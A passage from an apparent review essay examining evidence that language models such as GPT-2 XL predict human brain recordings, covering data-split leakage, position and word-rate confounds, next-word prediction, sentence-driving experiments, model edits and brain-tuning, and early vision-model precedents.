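| Sentence 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Sentence 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

If sentence 2 is in the test set and the others are in the training set, the regression predicts roughly a blend of the brain's responses to sentences 1 and 3, because sentence 2's row overlaps with theirs. If the whole passage is in the test set, its four columns contained only zeros during training, so the regression has learned nothing about them and makes the same prediction for every sentence in the passage. The baseline therefore scores zero with contiguous splits.

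With shuffled splits, a baseline that only encoded which items were neighbours did as well as GPT-2 XL or better on all three datasets, and GPT-2 XL never significantly outperformed it. The baseline accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in the passages, over 50% in the sentences and nearly 100% in the stories. Some of this overlap may still reflect language, since neighbouring sentences tend to share a topic as well as a moment in time, and these datasets can't separate the two. But a score that this baseline can match is not evidence that a model processes language as people do.

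GPT-2 XL's score fell with contiguous splits but stayed significantly above the baseline's, so the leak didn't account for the whole match. But it did distort comparisons. GPT-2 XL's early and late layers predicted the passages best with shuffled splits, while its middle layers did best with contiguous splits. Across the 48 layers, the two sets of scores correlated at between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how the researchers reduced each sentence to a single list of numbers. The stories showed a similar reversal for two of the three reduction methods. The ECoG sentences showed no reversal, and their two sets of scores correlated at 0.5 to 0.6.

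(There is a loose end here. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, an earlier version of the reanalysis, noted that the scores Schrimpf and colleagues released online for the passages follow the shuffled pattern, with the middle layers worst, while the plot in their article doesn't. They couldn't say why.)

Schrimpf and colleagues found that unidirectional transformers such as GPT-2, which read only from left to right, matched the brain better than bidirectional ones, which also use later words. Part of that advantage came from using the model's activity at the last token of each sentence, which was always the full stop. On the passages, with contiguous splits, the unidirectional model was significantly better in 51% of the pairings using the last token, but in fewer than 10% using the average or sum over the whole sentence.

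The link between next-word prediction and brain score held up worst. Hadidi and colleagues took the 36 models that both studies had tested and reused the original next-word scores. With contiguous splits, the correlation was significant in every dataset when they included the two static models, but in none when they used only the other 34, which all take context into account. One exception was a subgroup, the unidirectional models, for which the correlation held on the passages when the researchers used the last token. The static models are bad at predicting both the next word and brain responses, so including them was enough to make the overall correlation significant. The data still support the claim that models that use context beat models that don't, but this is much weaker than the claim that the brain shares GPT-2's goal of predicting the next word.

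### Position, word rate and GloVe

Contiguous splits stop the leak between neighbours, but they don't control for simple properties that recur from one passage to the next. If people's brains respond more strongly to the opening sentence of a passage, whatever it says, a regression can learn this from the training passages and apply it to new ones. A language model that represents sentence position will then score well for a reason that has little to do with meaning.

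Hadidi and colleagues therefore encoded the simple properties directly. For the passages, they used each sentence's position in the passage and its word count. For the ECoG sentences, which all had eight words, they used each word's position in the sentence. For the stories, they used the number of words in each two-second stretch and a signal that rises for a while after the story begins and then stays flat. They also tried adding GloVe vectors, which helped only with the passages.

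To find how much of GPT-2 XL's score these features account for, they fitted one regression on the simple features, one on GPT-2 XL, and one on both together:

share accounted for = 1 − (R²(both) − R²(simple)) / R²(GPT-2 XL),

where R² is the share of variance that each regression explains in the held-out data. If GPT-2 XL explains 10% of the variance alone, the simple features explain 9%, and both together explain 10.5%, then GPT-2 XL adds 1.5 points to the simple features. That is 15% of its own score, so the simple features account for the other 85%. The actual results, all with contiguous splits, were as follows:

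| | Passages (fMRI) | Sentences (ECoG) | Stories (fMRI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple features | Position, number of words, GloVe | Position | Position, word rate |
| Share of trained GPT-2 XL's score they account for | Over 85% | Over 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Where GPT-2 XL adds significantly to them | 3.4% of voxels | 4.7% of electrodes | None of 60 regions |
| Share of untrained GPT-2 XL's score that position and word rate account for | Over 98% | Over 98% | Over 98% |

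Three other language models with different designs gave much the same results as the trained GPT-2 XL.

The last row of the table undermines the claim about architecture. An untrained transformer does predict brain activity, but only because it encodes a sentence's position and number of words, and adding it to those features did not improve the prediction anywhere. Feghhi and colleagues explain that GPT-2 adds a vector to each word according to its place in the text. These vectors are random before training but the same for every text, so sentences at the same place in different passages get similar representations. The model also encodes sentence length because its units' activation function turns inputs centred on zero into outputs with a positive average, and the sum of these outputs over a sentence grows with the number of words. Neither effect is what people mean by brain-like processing,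 but researchers had already begun to build on the original finding. Hadidi and colleagues recount that AlKhamissi and coworkers designed a new architecture around it and proposed thinking of the brain's language system as an untrained encoder that feeds a trained decoder.

How damaging the other rows are depends on why position predicts brain responses. In the stories, position seems to be a nuisance variable, since the signal drifts at the start of a recording. Antonello and colleagues dropped the first 100 seconds of each test story for this reason in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*. But in the ECoG data, activity at many electrodes rises word by word through a sentence, and the researchers who collected the data interpreted the rise as the brain building up the sentence's meaning. If they're right, a position feature gets credit for predicting a response to language.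 The passages may have a similar problem, because many of them present their information in the same order. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the brain responses that position predicts reflect position itself, the language that goes with it, or both.

The method is also somewhat biased against large models, because a regression on GPT-2 XL's 1,600 units overfits more than a regression on five simple features. The part of the brain's response that only GPT-2 XL captures may therefore be larger than measured. On the passages, GPT-2 XL still predicted significantly better than the simple features when the researchers summed its activations over each sentence or used those of the last token. For the stories, the share in the table is unstable because GPT-2 XL explains so little of the brain's response.

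The criticism is also limited in scope. Of the 28 language studies using other recordings that Hadidi and colleagues reviewed, only one had used shuffled splits. They say their results concern three datasets and don't show a failure of the whole field. Studies with more data and more natural material often find that better next-word predictors match the brain better, and *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports a similar advantage for size. But *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022), a study of 102 people and 400 sentences, found that a model's brain score can eventually diverge from its skill at predicting the next word as training continues.

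### Does the brain predict the next word?

The podcast study doesn't depend on those three datasets, and its evidence for prediction looks more direct. If the vector for "Holmes" predicts brain activity before anyone has said the word, it's natural to conclude that the listener's brain has already retrieved it.

A regression can predict brain activity from the vector for the next word even if the brain predicts nothing. Suppose a brain responds only to the word it is hearing. Because "Holmes" often comes after "Sherlock", a regression given the vector for "Holmes" can learn to predict activity from half a second earlier, when the brain was responding to "Sherlock". This also works for words outside fixed phrases, because neighbouring words share subject matter and grammar.

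Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, tested whether this is enough to produce the effect. They first reproduced both findings in MEG recordings from three people who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes. Activity before a word began was predictable from the word's vector, and more so for words that were easy to guess. This worked with vectors from GPT-2 and GloVe, and even with random vectors that carry no information except which word is which.

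They then ran the same analysis on two systems that can't predict anything. In one, they replaced the brain recording at each moment with the static or random vector of the word being spoken. In the other, they replaced it with the loudness of the speech, both overall and in eight frequency bands. Both findings appeared in both systems, and did so again with the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used. The same pattern in a brain recording therefore doesn't prove that the brain predicts the next word.

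A second MEG dataset, from 27 people, gives the argument some independent support. A computer-generated voice read its stories, and easily guessed words had no advantage in the sound before they began and no reliable advantage in the brain recordings. Each person heard less than a tenth as many words as the Sherlock Holmes listeners, which could also explain the missing effect, but Schönmann and colleagues find the difference in the speech more convincing.

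The podcast study had included safeguards against this problem. One was to use random vectors and discard every pair of adjacent words that occurred more than once, so that the regression couldn't memorize pairs like "Sherlock Holmes". The effect remained in the brain data, which seemed to rule out the simpler explanation. But it also remains when the regression predicts the audio instead of brain activity. A more thorough correction is to subtract from each word's vector whatever a regression can predict from the previous word's vector. The corrected vectors no longer predicted one another, but they still predicted the earlier sound. The remainder of the vector for "Holmes" still identifies the word, and the same sound still tends to come before it, so the regression can relearn the connection.

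These results are compatible with the brain predicting upcoming words. Schönmann and colleagues think it probably does, because reading times, and brain responses after a word begins, vary with how predictable the word was. They suggest that a better test is whether brain activity before a word reveals more about that word than the preceding sounds and words do. Brain activity in their MEG data didn't, but it might in less noisy ECoG data.

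The correlation between next-word skill and brain scores needs a similar check in the datasets where it does hold. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) used fMRI from five people who had each listened to about five hours of podcast stories, and tested on held-out stories. They compared 97 sets of features, drawn from static word vectors, language models, translation models and programs for tasks such as labeling parts of speech. The better a set of features predicted the next word, the better it predicted brain responses, with a correlation of 0.85. The usual explanation is predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and corrects itself when the prediction is wrong.

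Antonello and Huth offer another explanation, which is that guessing the next word is one of many tasks that require a model to learn generally useful features of language. They measured how general each set of features was by how well it could reconstruct the other 96 sets. Generality correlated with brain scores at 0.86, about as strongly as next-word skill did. They also measured how well each set could reconstruct the internal activity of a program that translates English into German, and this correlated with brain scores at 0.78. By the logic of the original argument, this would mean that the goal of the brain's language system is to translate into German, but none of the five participants spoke German fluently.

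If they're right, the chance that a model with a different mechanism gets a good brain score is probably higher than the 0.7 used in the earlier Bayes' rule example.

Antonello and Huth also compared the layers of a single model, GPT-2 Small. The last of its twelve layers is the best at predicting the next word, but the ninth matches the brain best. If some part of the brain represented the same kind of prediction, the last layer should explain activity there that the ninth doesn't. They found no such place in the cortex. They don't count this as evidence against predictive coding, because fMRI may be too slow and coarse to pick up word-by-word predictions, and the brain might predict ideas rather than words. They ask anyone who thinks the brain predicts ideas to say what observation would count against that view.

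Recordings from electrodes inside the brain show a somewhat different pattern. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, went back to the podcast recordings and measured when each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers matched the brain best. In the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes part of Broca's area, a classical language area, the early layers matched best around the start of a word and deeper layers progressively later. For words that GPT-2 XL had guessed correctly, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match was 0.85. The early and late layers also each carried information that the best middle layer did not.

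This order is more specific evidence than a single overall score, because sentence lengths have no layers to put in order. But different mechanisms could produce it, since any system that starts from the word itself and gradually adds context would show roughly the same sequence. The order was also absent from a region close to the auditory cortex, where the language model is less informative.

### Choosing sentences to drive the brain

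The best positive evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers used a language model to choose new sentences. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, proceeded as follows:

1. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner. The researchers averaged the activity over the left-hemisphere language network and over the five people, which gave one number per sentence.
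2. They fitted an encoding model from the 22nd layer of GPT-2 XL to those numbers. On held-out sentences its predictions correlated with the responses at 0.38, against a noise ceiling of 0.56.
3. They ran about 1.8 million sentences from books, websites and other sources through the encoding model. They kept the 250 with the highest predicted response ("drive" sentences) and the 250 with the lowest ("suppress" sentences).
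4. Three new people read all 500 in the scanner, mixed in at random with the original 1,000.

"Turin loves me not, nor will" is a drive sentence, and "We were sitting on the couch" is a suppress sentence. In the new participants, drive sentences produced a response about 86% larger than ordinary sentences did, and suppress sentences produced one about 98% smaller. The researchers repeated the experiment with four more people, presenting each type of sentence in blocks. The effects were smaller, with the response to drive sentences 13% above the response to ordinary sentences and the response to suppress sentences 57% below it.

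The predictions also held for individual sentences. Across all 1,500 sentences, predicted and measured responses correlated at 0.43, out of a possible 0.62 or about that. The deliberately extreme sentences raised this correlation, and among the ordinary ones it was 0.30 out of a possible 0.39.

This design avoids the main problems with the earlier datasets. The sentences were all six words long and stood alone, so neither sentence length nor position in a passage could help prediction. The participants were new, so the encoding model couldn't rely on slow drifts in one person's signal. The chosen sentences also lay far outside the range of the training data, where a regression that had fit chance features of the original 1,000 sentences would probably have failed. The result is hard to explain unless GPT-2 XL represents something about sentences that matters to the language network in people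 generally.

The predictions held only partly in one experiment, in which Tuckute and colleagues changed random sentences step by step to raise or lower the predicted response. Two people then read the results. The sentences meant to raise the response did so, to 57% above baseline, but those meant to lower it didn't. The researchers think this is because the procedure often produced something closer to a list of words than a sentence, and the encoding model had never trained on word lists.

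The language network responded more strongly to surprising sentences and to those people rated as uncommon or hard to picture. Responses were strongest for sentences with middling ratings for grammar and plausibility, which were odd but still recognizable as language. For the ordinary sentences, ratings of how common a sentence seemed correlated with the brain response at −0.41. That isn't directly comparable with the encoding model's 0.30, because the −0.41 uses an average over ten people and the 0.30 uses a noisier average over three. Still, part of what the encoding model captures may be little more than how unusual a sentence is. It also captures something beyond surprise as GPT-2 and similar tools measure it, since encoding models that used only a measure of surprise performed substantially worse than the one that used GPT-2 XL's activations.

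The experiment therefore shows that a language model can help predict, and even control, brain responses in people whose data the researchers hadn't used to fit it. It provides much less evidence about mechanism. The target was a single number per sentence, how strongly the brain's whole language network responded, and many different processes could rank sentences in the same order. Tuckute and colleagues also got high scores on held-out sentences when they replaced GPT-2 XL with BERT, which learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, whereas listeners can't use words they haven't heard yet. Tuckute and colleagues say their method needs the model and the brain to have similar representations, but not similar implementations.

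Researchers could test such models more sharply by collecting brain data on sentences for which the models' predictions differ most, as Schrimpf and colleagues had already proposed. They could search the 1.8 million sentences for those on which the predictions of GPT-2 XL and BERT are furthest apart, instead of those with the most extreme predictions from one model.

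## What happens to the match when the language model is changed

Besides choosing better sentences, researchers can separate rival explanations of a brain score by changing the language model and seeing what happens to the score. They have trained models for longer, made them bigger, trained them on Chinese instead of English, and removed specific knowledge from them.

Researchers who change the model are trying to decide between two explanations for the match. One is shared input statistics, meaning that text has regularities that any capable learner would pick up, including the brain. The other is shared computation, meaning that the model and the brain process sentences by similar steps. If shared statistics explain the match, a model's score should depend on what it has learned, regardless of how it works inside. If shared computation explains it, two models that have learned the same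 things but work differently should get different scores. Such pairs are hard to find because almost any change to how a model works also changes what it learns.

Researchers can still learn more by changing a model than by comparing existing ones. Language models that predict the next word well also tend to be larger, to have been trained on more text and to know more grammar, so a correlation between next-word prediction and brain score can't show which of these affects the score. A researcher can test whether one of them does by changing it and keeping the others the same.

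### Longer training

In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tracked the brain scores of eight Pythia language models during training. They compared 34 copies of each model, saved at different points in training, with five sets of brain recordings. The models have between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and each learned from about 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words. The researchers held out whole topics or stories for testing, which prevents the leak between neighbouring sentences that Hadidi and colleagues found. From each model they used only the 128 units that respond most selectively to sentences, much as the localizer picks out voxels.

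For roughly the first 128 million tokens of training, a model matched the brain no better than before training. Its score then rose steeply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens, less than 3% of the way through training, and then stayed level or declined. Small and large models followed similar curves. The match with the primary visual cortex, which isn't part of the language network, stayed flat throughout, so the rise wasn't just a general improvement in fitting brain signals.

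The researchers then looked for abilities that developed on the same schedule as the brain scores. They distinguish formal linguistic competence, knowledge of the rules of a language, from functional competence, the use of language to reason about the world. The formal tests include pairs of sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here", and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. The functional tests are six sets of questions about science, social situations, everyday physics and common sense. Grammar scores levelled off early, as the brain scores did, while functional scores kept rising. Grammar scores also predicted the brain scores significantly better than functional scores did.

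Brain scores began to rise before grammar scores did, which is hard to explain if grammar drives them, although AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a test marked right or wrong can hide gradual progress. They also checked SmolLM2, a model from another family, between 250 billion and 4 trillion tokens, and concluded that it fits the same pattern. But its average brain score rose from 0.50 to 0.54 while its functional score rose from 0.52 to 0.57, so there is little contrast between them. The average brain score also combines very different results, since SmolLM2 reached about 100% of the noise ceiling on the passages but never more than 5% on one of the story datasets.

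Still, the plateau counts against the view that language models become steadily more brain-like as they improve. It fits well with the explanation that the match comes from shared input statistics, since grammatical regularities turn up in nearly every sentence and models of every size would learn them early. It also limits what we can learn from a brain score based on the language network, since a model could become much better at reasoning, or start to reason in a less human way, without its score changing. AlKhamissi and colleagues explain that they couldn't compare the models with the regions people use for reasoning because the sentences in existing datasets don't engage those regions reliably.

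A model can also keep a good brain score while its behaviour becomes less like a person's. AlKhamissi and colleagues measured how hard each word of some stories was by how long 180 people took to read it. Early in training, the words to which a model gave a low probability tended to be the ones that people read slowly, and copies that matched reading times better also had better brain scores. After about 2 billion tokens, the relation between brain score and the match to reading times faded, and in the larger models it eventually turned negative. The researchers' explanation is that by then the models were overtaking people at guessing the next word and relied on regularities that readers don't use. The relation between brain score and next-word skill weakened at about the same point.

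Hosseini and coworkers found in 2024 that models trained on about 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, already match the brain well. This answers the objection that language models need too much text to be informative about people. But it shows only that this much text contains the regularities that drive the score, and children might find those regularities in a different way. The finding also seems inconsistent with results from the Pythia models, which had barely begun to improve after that much training. The 2024 study tested two models at four points in training, and only on the passages.

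AlKhamissi and colleagues also revisited untrained models, which scored about half as well as trained ones even with whole topics held out. To find out why, they built small untrained networks of several designs. Networks that combine words across the sentence beat those that use only the last word, and even a plain average of the word vectors did fairly well. The researchers take this as a sign that combining words over time is itself brain-like. Hadidi and colleagues' explanation, that untrained models encode little beyond a sentence's position and number of words, may also apply here. An average of *n* random vectors gets shorter as *n* grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, so it encodes the number of words even though averaging involves no linguistic analysis.

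### Bigger models

*Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* tests how model size affects the match, using ECoG recordings from epilepsy patients who listened to a half-hour podcast. Among models of 82 million to 70 billion parameters, larger ones predicted the recordings better, up to a plateau at about 7 billion. Because larger models have often trained on more text too, the researchers also compared four models of 125 million to 20 billion parameters trained on the same text. Prediction still improved with size, and the larger models significantly outperformed the smallest at about a third of the 160 electrodes.

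A bigger model also gives the regression more to work with. The smallest models in the study describe each word with 768 numbers and the largest with 8,192, and more columns mean more ways to fit a brain response, whether or not the model is more brain-like. The researchers therefore reduced every model to the 50 directions in which its activity varied most. Bigger models still did better, though all the scores were much lower. (They computed the directions separately for the training and test data, so a given column needn't mean the same thing in both. That may be one reason for the drop.)

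AlKhamissi and colleagues got the opposite result with a fixed number of units. Their average brain score fell as the models grew from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. The ranking barely changed when they allowed 1,024 or 4,096 units, which addresses the concern that a fixed limit could be unfair to large models, whose knowledge of grammar may be spread over thousands of units. The two studies also used different recordings, so it's unclear which difference matters.

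Even if size does improve the match, that would be weak evidence for shared computation, because the larger models in the podcast study were also better at predicting the podcast's next word and so had learned more about the regularities of English. The smallest of the four models matched the brain best about three quarters of the way through its layers, while the largest matched it best in the first quarter at most electrodes. This shift counts against a simple correspondence between a model's layers and fixed stages of processing in the brain. Some of the ordering may remain, however, because the familiar sequence of brain regions reappeared among electrodes best predicted by layers in the first half of the largest model.

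### Different training text

Changing the language of the training text has a much larger effect. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* uses fMRI from 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. It mainly compares two models of the same design and size. LLaMA-2-7B was trained on text that was about 90% English, and Baichuan2-7B on text that was about 55% Chinese. The table gives the scores of both models, and of XLM-R, which was trained on many languages, as shares of the noise ceiling.

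| Model | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B (mostly English) | 85% | 50% | 70% |
| Baichuan2-7B (mostly Chinese) | 59% | 85% | 54% |
| XLM-R (multilingual) | 83% | 82% | 81% |

The abstract says that Baichuan2 matched English worst, but in these figures its worst match was French. The three groups were scanned at three different institutions, so differences between columns may partly reflect equipment. Equipment can't explain why the two 7B models swap places between the English and Chinese columns, since both models were compared with the same recordings in each language.

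The transformer architecture therefore isn't enough for a good match, and the model must also have learned the language. We would expect this if the match came from shared input statistics, but it doesn't rule out shared computation. The brain activity of someone who knows only English would presumably also be a poor predictor of a Chinese listener's, and we wouldn't conclude from this that their brains work differently.

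*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) also tested three models trained to fill in missing items in protein sequences, much as the study's BERT-style models were trained to do with text. On fMRI from six people reading 243 sentences, none of the protein models scored above 0.03, while the weakest text model scored 0.23. So a transformer's design and training to fill in blanks aren't enough to make it match the brain. But a protein model's vocabulary is little more than the letters that stand for amino acids, so an English sentence is close to gibberish as input. Both explanations imply that a model that can't read the sentences won't predict people's brain responses to them.

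A more informative comparison keeps the language fixed and replaces the transformer with static word vectors. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* does this with the same *Little Prince* recordings, comparing mBERT, a multilingual transformer, with FastText word vectors. If the match depended on how transformers combine words, mBERT should have matched the brain recordings more closely, but FastText did as well or better in all three languages.

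Context still contributes something. In the English mBERT, the last layer predicted something that the layer-0 word vectors missed in 46 of the 416 brain regions, while the reverse was true in none. The researchers also gave mBERT only the sentence being spoken, about 15 words on average, and chose a story with simple grammar, which limited how much context could help. In the podcast study, where each model could use as much of the preceding transcript as it could hold, even the smallest of the four models clearly beat GloVe. This suggests that context helps when there is enough of it, but that much of the match comes from information about how individual words are used. Static vectors do no computation on the sentence, so whatever they predict can't be evidence that brains and transformers process sentences alike.

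### Removing one thing at a time

Training on different text changes thousands of things at once. To find out which of them the brain score depends on, researchers can remove a single kind of information from a trained model. A simple way to remove word length, for example, goes like this:

1. Run the model on the words that people heard, and record its activations.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the activations from the number of letters in each word.
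3. Subtract the prediction. What remains no longer varies linearly with word length.
4. Fit the encoding model again, using only the remainder, and see how far the score falls.

If the brain score falls when word length is removed from a language model's representations, the size of the fall shows how much the score depended on word length, or on anything correlated with it. Toneva used evidence of this kind to show that text models predict activity in the auditory cortex by tracking word length. The brain score alone couldn't have shown this, because it could be just as high if the models had learned something about sound.

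Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, removed several simple properties from text and speech models, using fMRI from people who read and listened to the same stories. In the early auditory cortex, removing information about the number of words alone lowered prediction scores by more than 25%. Text models could still predict the later language regions after the removals. Speech models kept much of their match with the early auditory cortex but lost all of it in the later language regions, so what had looked like a grasp of language there came from simple properties of the stimulus.

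This pattern is convincing because the same removals had different effects in different places. If the removals had simply ruined the activations, prediction would have failed everywhere.

Removing one feature from a model's representations can easily remove others too. The shortest English words are mostly grammatical ones, such as "of" and "the", so subtracting whatever word length predicts also blurs the difference between grammatical words and words like "elephant". Some of the fall in the score could therefore reflect lost grammar. The subtraction can also leave some word-length information behind, if the model encodes it in a way that a linear regression can't detect.

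In a second experiment, Parra set the positional encodings of trained models, the vectors that mark each word's place in the text, to zero. Brain scores fell by as much as 0.4, and Parra concludes that the match depends on the structure of sentences. That may be true, but the models had learned to rely on these encodings. Without them, every later layer receives input unlike anything it received in training, so the models would probably do badly at most things. Scores fell more for models that process text only from left to right than for models that use the words on both sides, which may be able to infer the order.

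Changing a model in two different ways can help show why its match to the brain improves. Merlin and Toneva (2024), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, first trained a model further on the story that participants had read. This improved its next-word predictions and its brain score, but it could also have taught the model more about the story's words. So they also scrambled the word order, which impairs next-word prediction but preserves what the model knows about each word. They compared the versions and found that better prediction and better knowledge of words couldn't account for all of the improvement in brain score. The rest presumably has to do with how words combine. This is evidence against the idea that brain scores reflect only word meanings, but any capable learner could also pick up from text how words combine.

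### Training a model away from the brain

Each of these edits targets a property chosen in advance. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, instead tried to remove everything in a model that predicts brain activity. They used BERT, a small GPT-2 and a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The fMRI data came from eight people who read a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six who read 11 radio stories.

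They attached a small component to each model that predicts fMRI responses from its activations. Training improves this component as usual, but the correction signal changes sign as it passes back into the language model. The component therefore gets better at finding information about the brain while the model changes so as to leave less of it to find. Meanwhile, the model also continues to train on ordinary text prediction, so that it doesn't lose its language. The total loss, which training reduces, is

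L = 0.1 · L(text) + 10 · L(brain),

where L(text) is the usual error in predicting words, and L(brain) is minus the squared correlation between predicted and measured responses, averaged over voxels. Squaring matters because a prediction that is reliably backwards also contains information.

This kind of training might damage a model whatever the target. To check, Merlin and Toneva trained control models in the same way but with the fMRI images in shuffled order, so that training had no real link to the brain to remove. They compared an edited model with its control only if the two predicted held-out text equally well and the edited model matched the brain significantly less well.

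They then gave both versions more than 200 language tests and counted how often each did significantly better. Overall, the models that had lost their brain alignment did worse. The losses seemed largest in grammar and word meaning, but averaged over all models and datasets, the difference wasn't significant for any single area of language. Results also varied by model. For GPT-2 trained on *Harry Potter*, the overall effect just missed significance (p = 0.055). For GPT-2 trained on the radio stories, the results were inconsistent because the training had removed less of the match.

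Merlin and Toneva suggest that brain alignment is necessary for a model to keep its linguistic competence. I would expect the same result if the brain and the model merely shared information. Brain responses depend on grammar and word meaning, so training that removes whatever predicts those responses will tend to remove grammar and word meaning too, and the model will then fail tests of them. This would happen even if the model and the brain had acquired the information in different ways. Shuffled images can't control for this, because they give the training nothing meaningful to remove. A better control would remove a similar amount of linguistic information that brain recordings don't reflect. If that did less harm, there would be reason to think the brain-related information was especially important to linguistic competence.

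### Training a model towards the brain

The opposite edit is brain-tuning, in which researchers train a model further to predict brain recordings. Merlin and Toneva also brain-tuned their models, and the tuned version beat the control on the language tests in every setting. It usually beat the original, untuned model too, but the original won in some settings. Part of the advantage over the control may therefore come from harm that the shuffled training did to the control.

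The case is stronger for speech models, which have more room to improve. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) trained speech models on fMRI from people listening to stories. The models became better at tasks that depend on meaning, without losing their basic speech abilities. They also matched the brain's semantic regions as well as larger models did, while relying less on simple acoustic properties. The researchers credit these results to training on both the auditory cortex and the later language regions. They expect that training on the auditory cortex alone wouldn't have improved performance on tasks that depend on meaning, and training on the language regions alone would have damaged the models' speech abilities.

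According to Toneva, brain-tuned models can also predict new people's responses to new stories, so they haven't just memorized the quirks of a few brains. However, the method usually needs more data than any one study collects.

Brain-tuning shows that brain recordings contain information about language that the original model lacked, or at least didn't use. This gives some reason to doubt that the two already compute alike. If ordinary training had led a speech model to process language as the brain does, the recordings should have added little. A better match after tuning doesn't show that the model has adopted the brain's method either, because the training rewards correct predictions of the fMRI signal, and the model can use any method that produces them.

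### Abstraction

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) bring together the evidence from training, editing and tuning in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*. They wanted to explain why a model's middle layers usually predict brain activity better than its last layer, which is the best at predicting the next word.

The proposed explanation uses a quantity called intrinsic dimension. Each point on a crumpled sheet of paper has three coordinates in space, but two numbers are enough to locate it on the sheet, so the sheet's intrinsic dimension is two. Similarly, a layer of a language model may use thousands of numbers per word while its activity varies in far fewer independent ways. The intrinsic dimension estimates the number of these ways. Earlier work had found that this number peaks in the middle layers, around the point where the models represent abstract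 properties of a sentence rather than its surface features.

Cheng and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension in six language models and three speech models. They compared the results with fMRI from three people who had each heard about 20 hours of podcasts, and with ECoG from nine patients. The layer with the highest intrinsic dimension, or one right next to it, usually predicted brain activity best. Once they took intrinsic dimension into account, how well a layer predicted the next word did not help explain the fMRI scores. For ECoG it still had an effect, but only about a quarter as large. As the largest Pythia model was trained, its intrinsic dimension and fMRI scores rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

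Because these findings are correlational, Cheng and colleagues also changed the models. When they fine-tuned one layer of a speech model to predict brain responses, both its intrinsic dimension and the amount of information about meaning in its activations went up. They also tested random features with a high intrinsic dimension but no knowledge of language. These predicted the fMRI responses poorly, with correlations that levelled off at about 0.04, while layers of real models with lower dimensions got above 0.1. High dimension alone is therefore not enough, and Cheng and colleagues regard it as a symptom of learning rich features of language. The tuning experiment doesn't quite settle the direction of cause, because it shows that a better match with the brain brings richer meaning, but the explanation also needs richer meaning to bring a better match.

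The *Little Prince* study found something different. In mBERT, neither intrinsic dimension, which peaked at layer 10 of 12, nor skill at next-word prediction followed the brain scores across layers. Cheng and colleagues had far more data per person and gave their language models at least 256 tokens of context instead of one sentence, so I trust their measurements more. But they tested only English and no BERT-style text models, so the pattern they found may not hold for every kind of language model.

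If they are right, their result favours shared input statistics as the explanation for the match. It also supports Antonello and Huth's view that next-word prediction is only one of the tasks that could teach a model such features. On that view, a model with a different goal and design could match the brain just as well.

In *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used MEG recordings of people reading or listening to stories to look for ways that language models differ from the brain. They found that the models captured social and emotional understanding poorly, as well as common sense about the physical world. When they trained models further on these areas, the match with the brain improved.

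This seems to conflict with AlKhamissi and colleagues' finding that brain scores track grammar much more closely than knowledge of the world. The recordings probably explain the difference. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked only at the language network, while MEG picks up activity from much of the brain, including regions that people use to think about what other people want or why a glass fell off a table. A model that encodes more of this kind of information can predict more of the activity there. Its brain score would improve just as much if it inferred what a character wants in a way that no person does.

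## Predicting brain responses to images and video

The language studies took their method from research on vision. In 2014, two groups reported that networks trained to classify objects matched the highest stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway better than the other models they tried. This pathway, the ventral stream, starts in area V1, where neurons respond mainly to edges, and continues through V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, where some neurons respond to whole objects such as chairs or faces.

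Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, recorded from 168 sites in monkeys' IT cortex while the animals viewed 5,760 images of objects on unrelated backgrounds. They ran the images through thousands of small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in an image. Some networks had random settings. The researchers selected others for how well they sorted the objects into eight categories, without using neural data. Networks that sorted objects better tended to predict the neural responses better, with a correlation of 0.55 among the random networks and 0.78 among the selected ones.

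They then built a larger network that sorted objects about as well as people do. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model, and its middle layers predicted V4 well. A hypothetical model given only the correct label for every image predicted IT above chance, but significantly worse than the network did.

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, used RSA to compare 37 model representations with fMRI from people and single-cell recordings from monkeys. A deep network trained on 1.2 million labelled photos came closest, but it separated animals from inanimate objects less sharply than IT does. It matched the human data fully only after the researchers reweighted its layers and added features trained to make such distinctions. They suggested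 that a model might need a great many labelled images to resemble IT. The need for labels now looks doubtful, because networks that learn from unlabelled images also predict visual cortex well.

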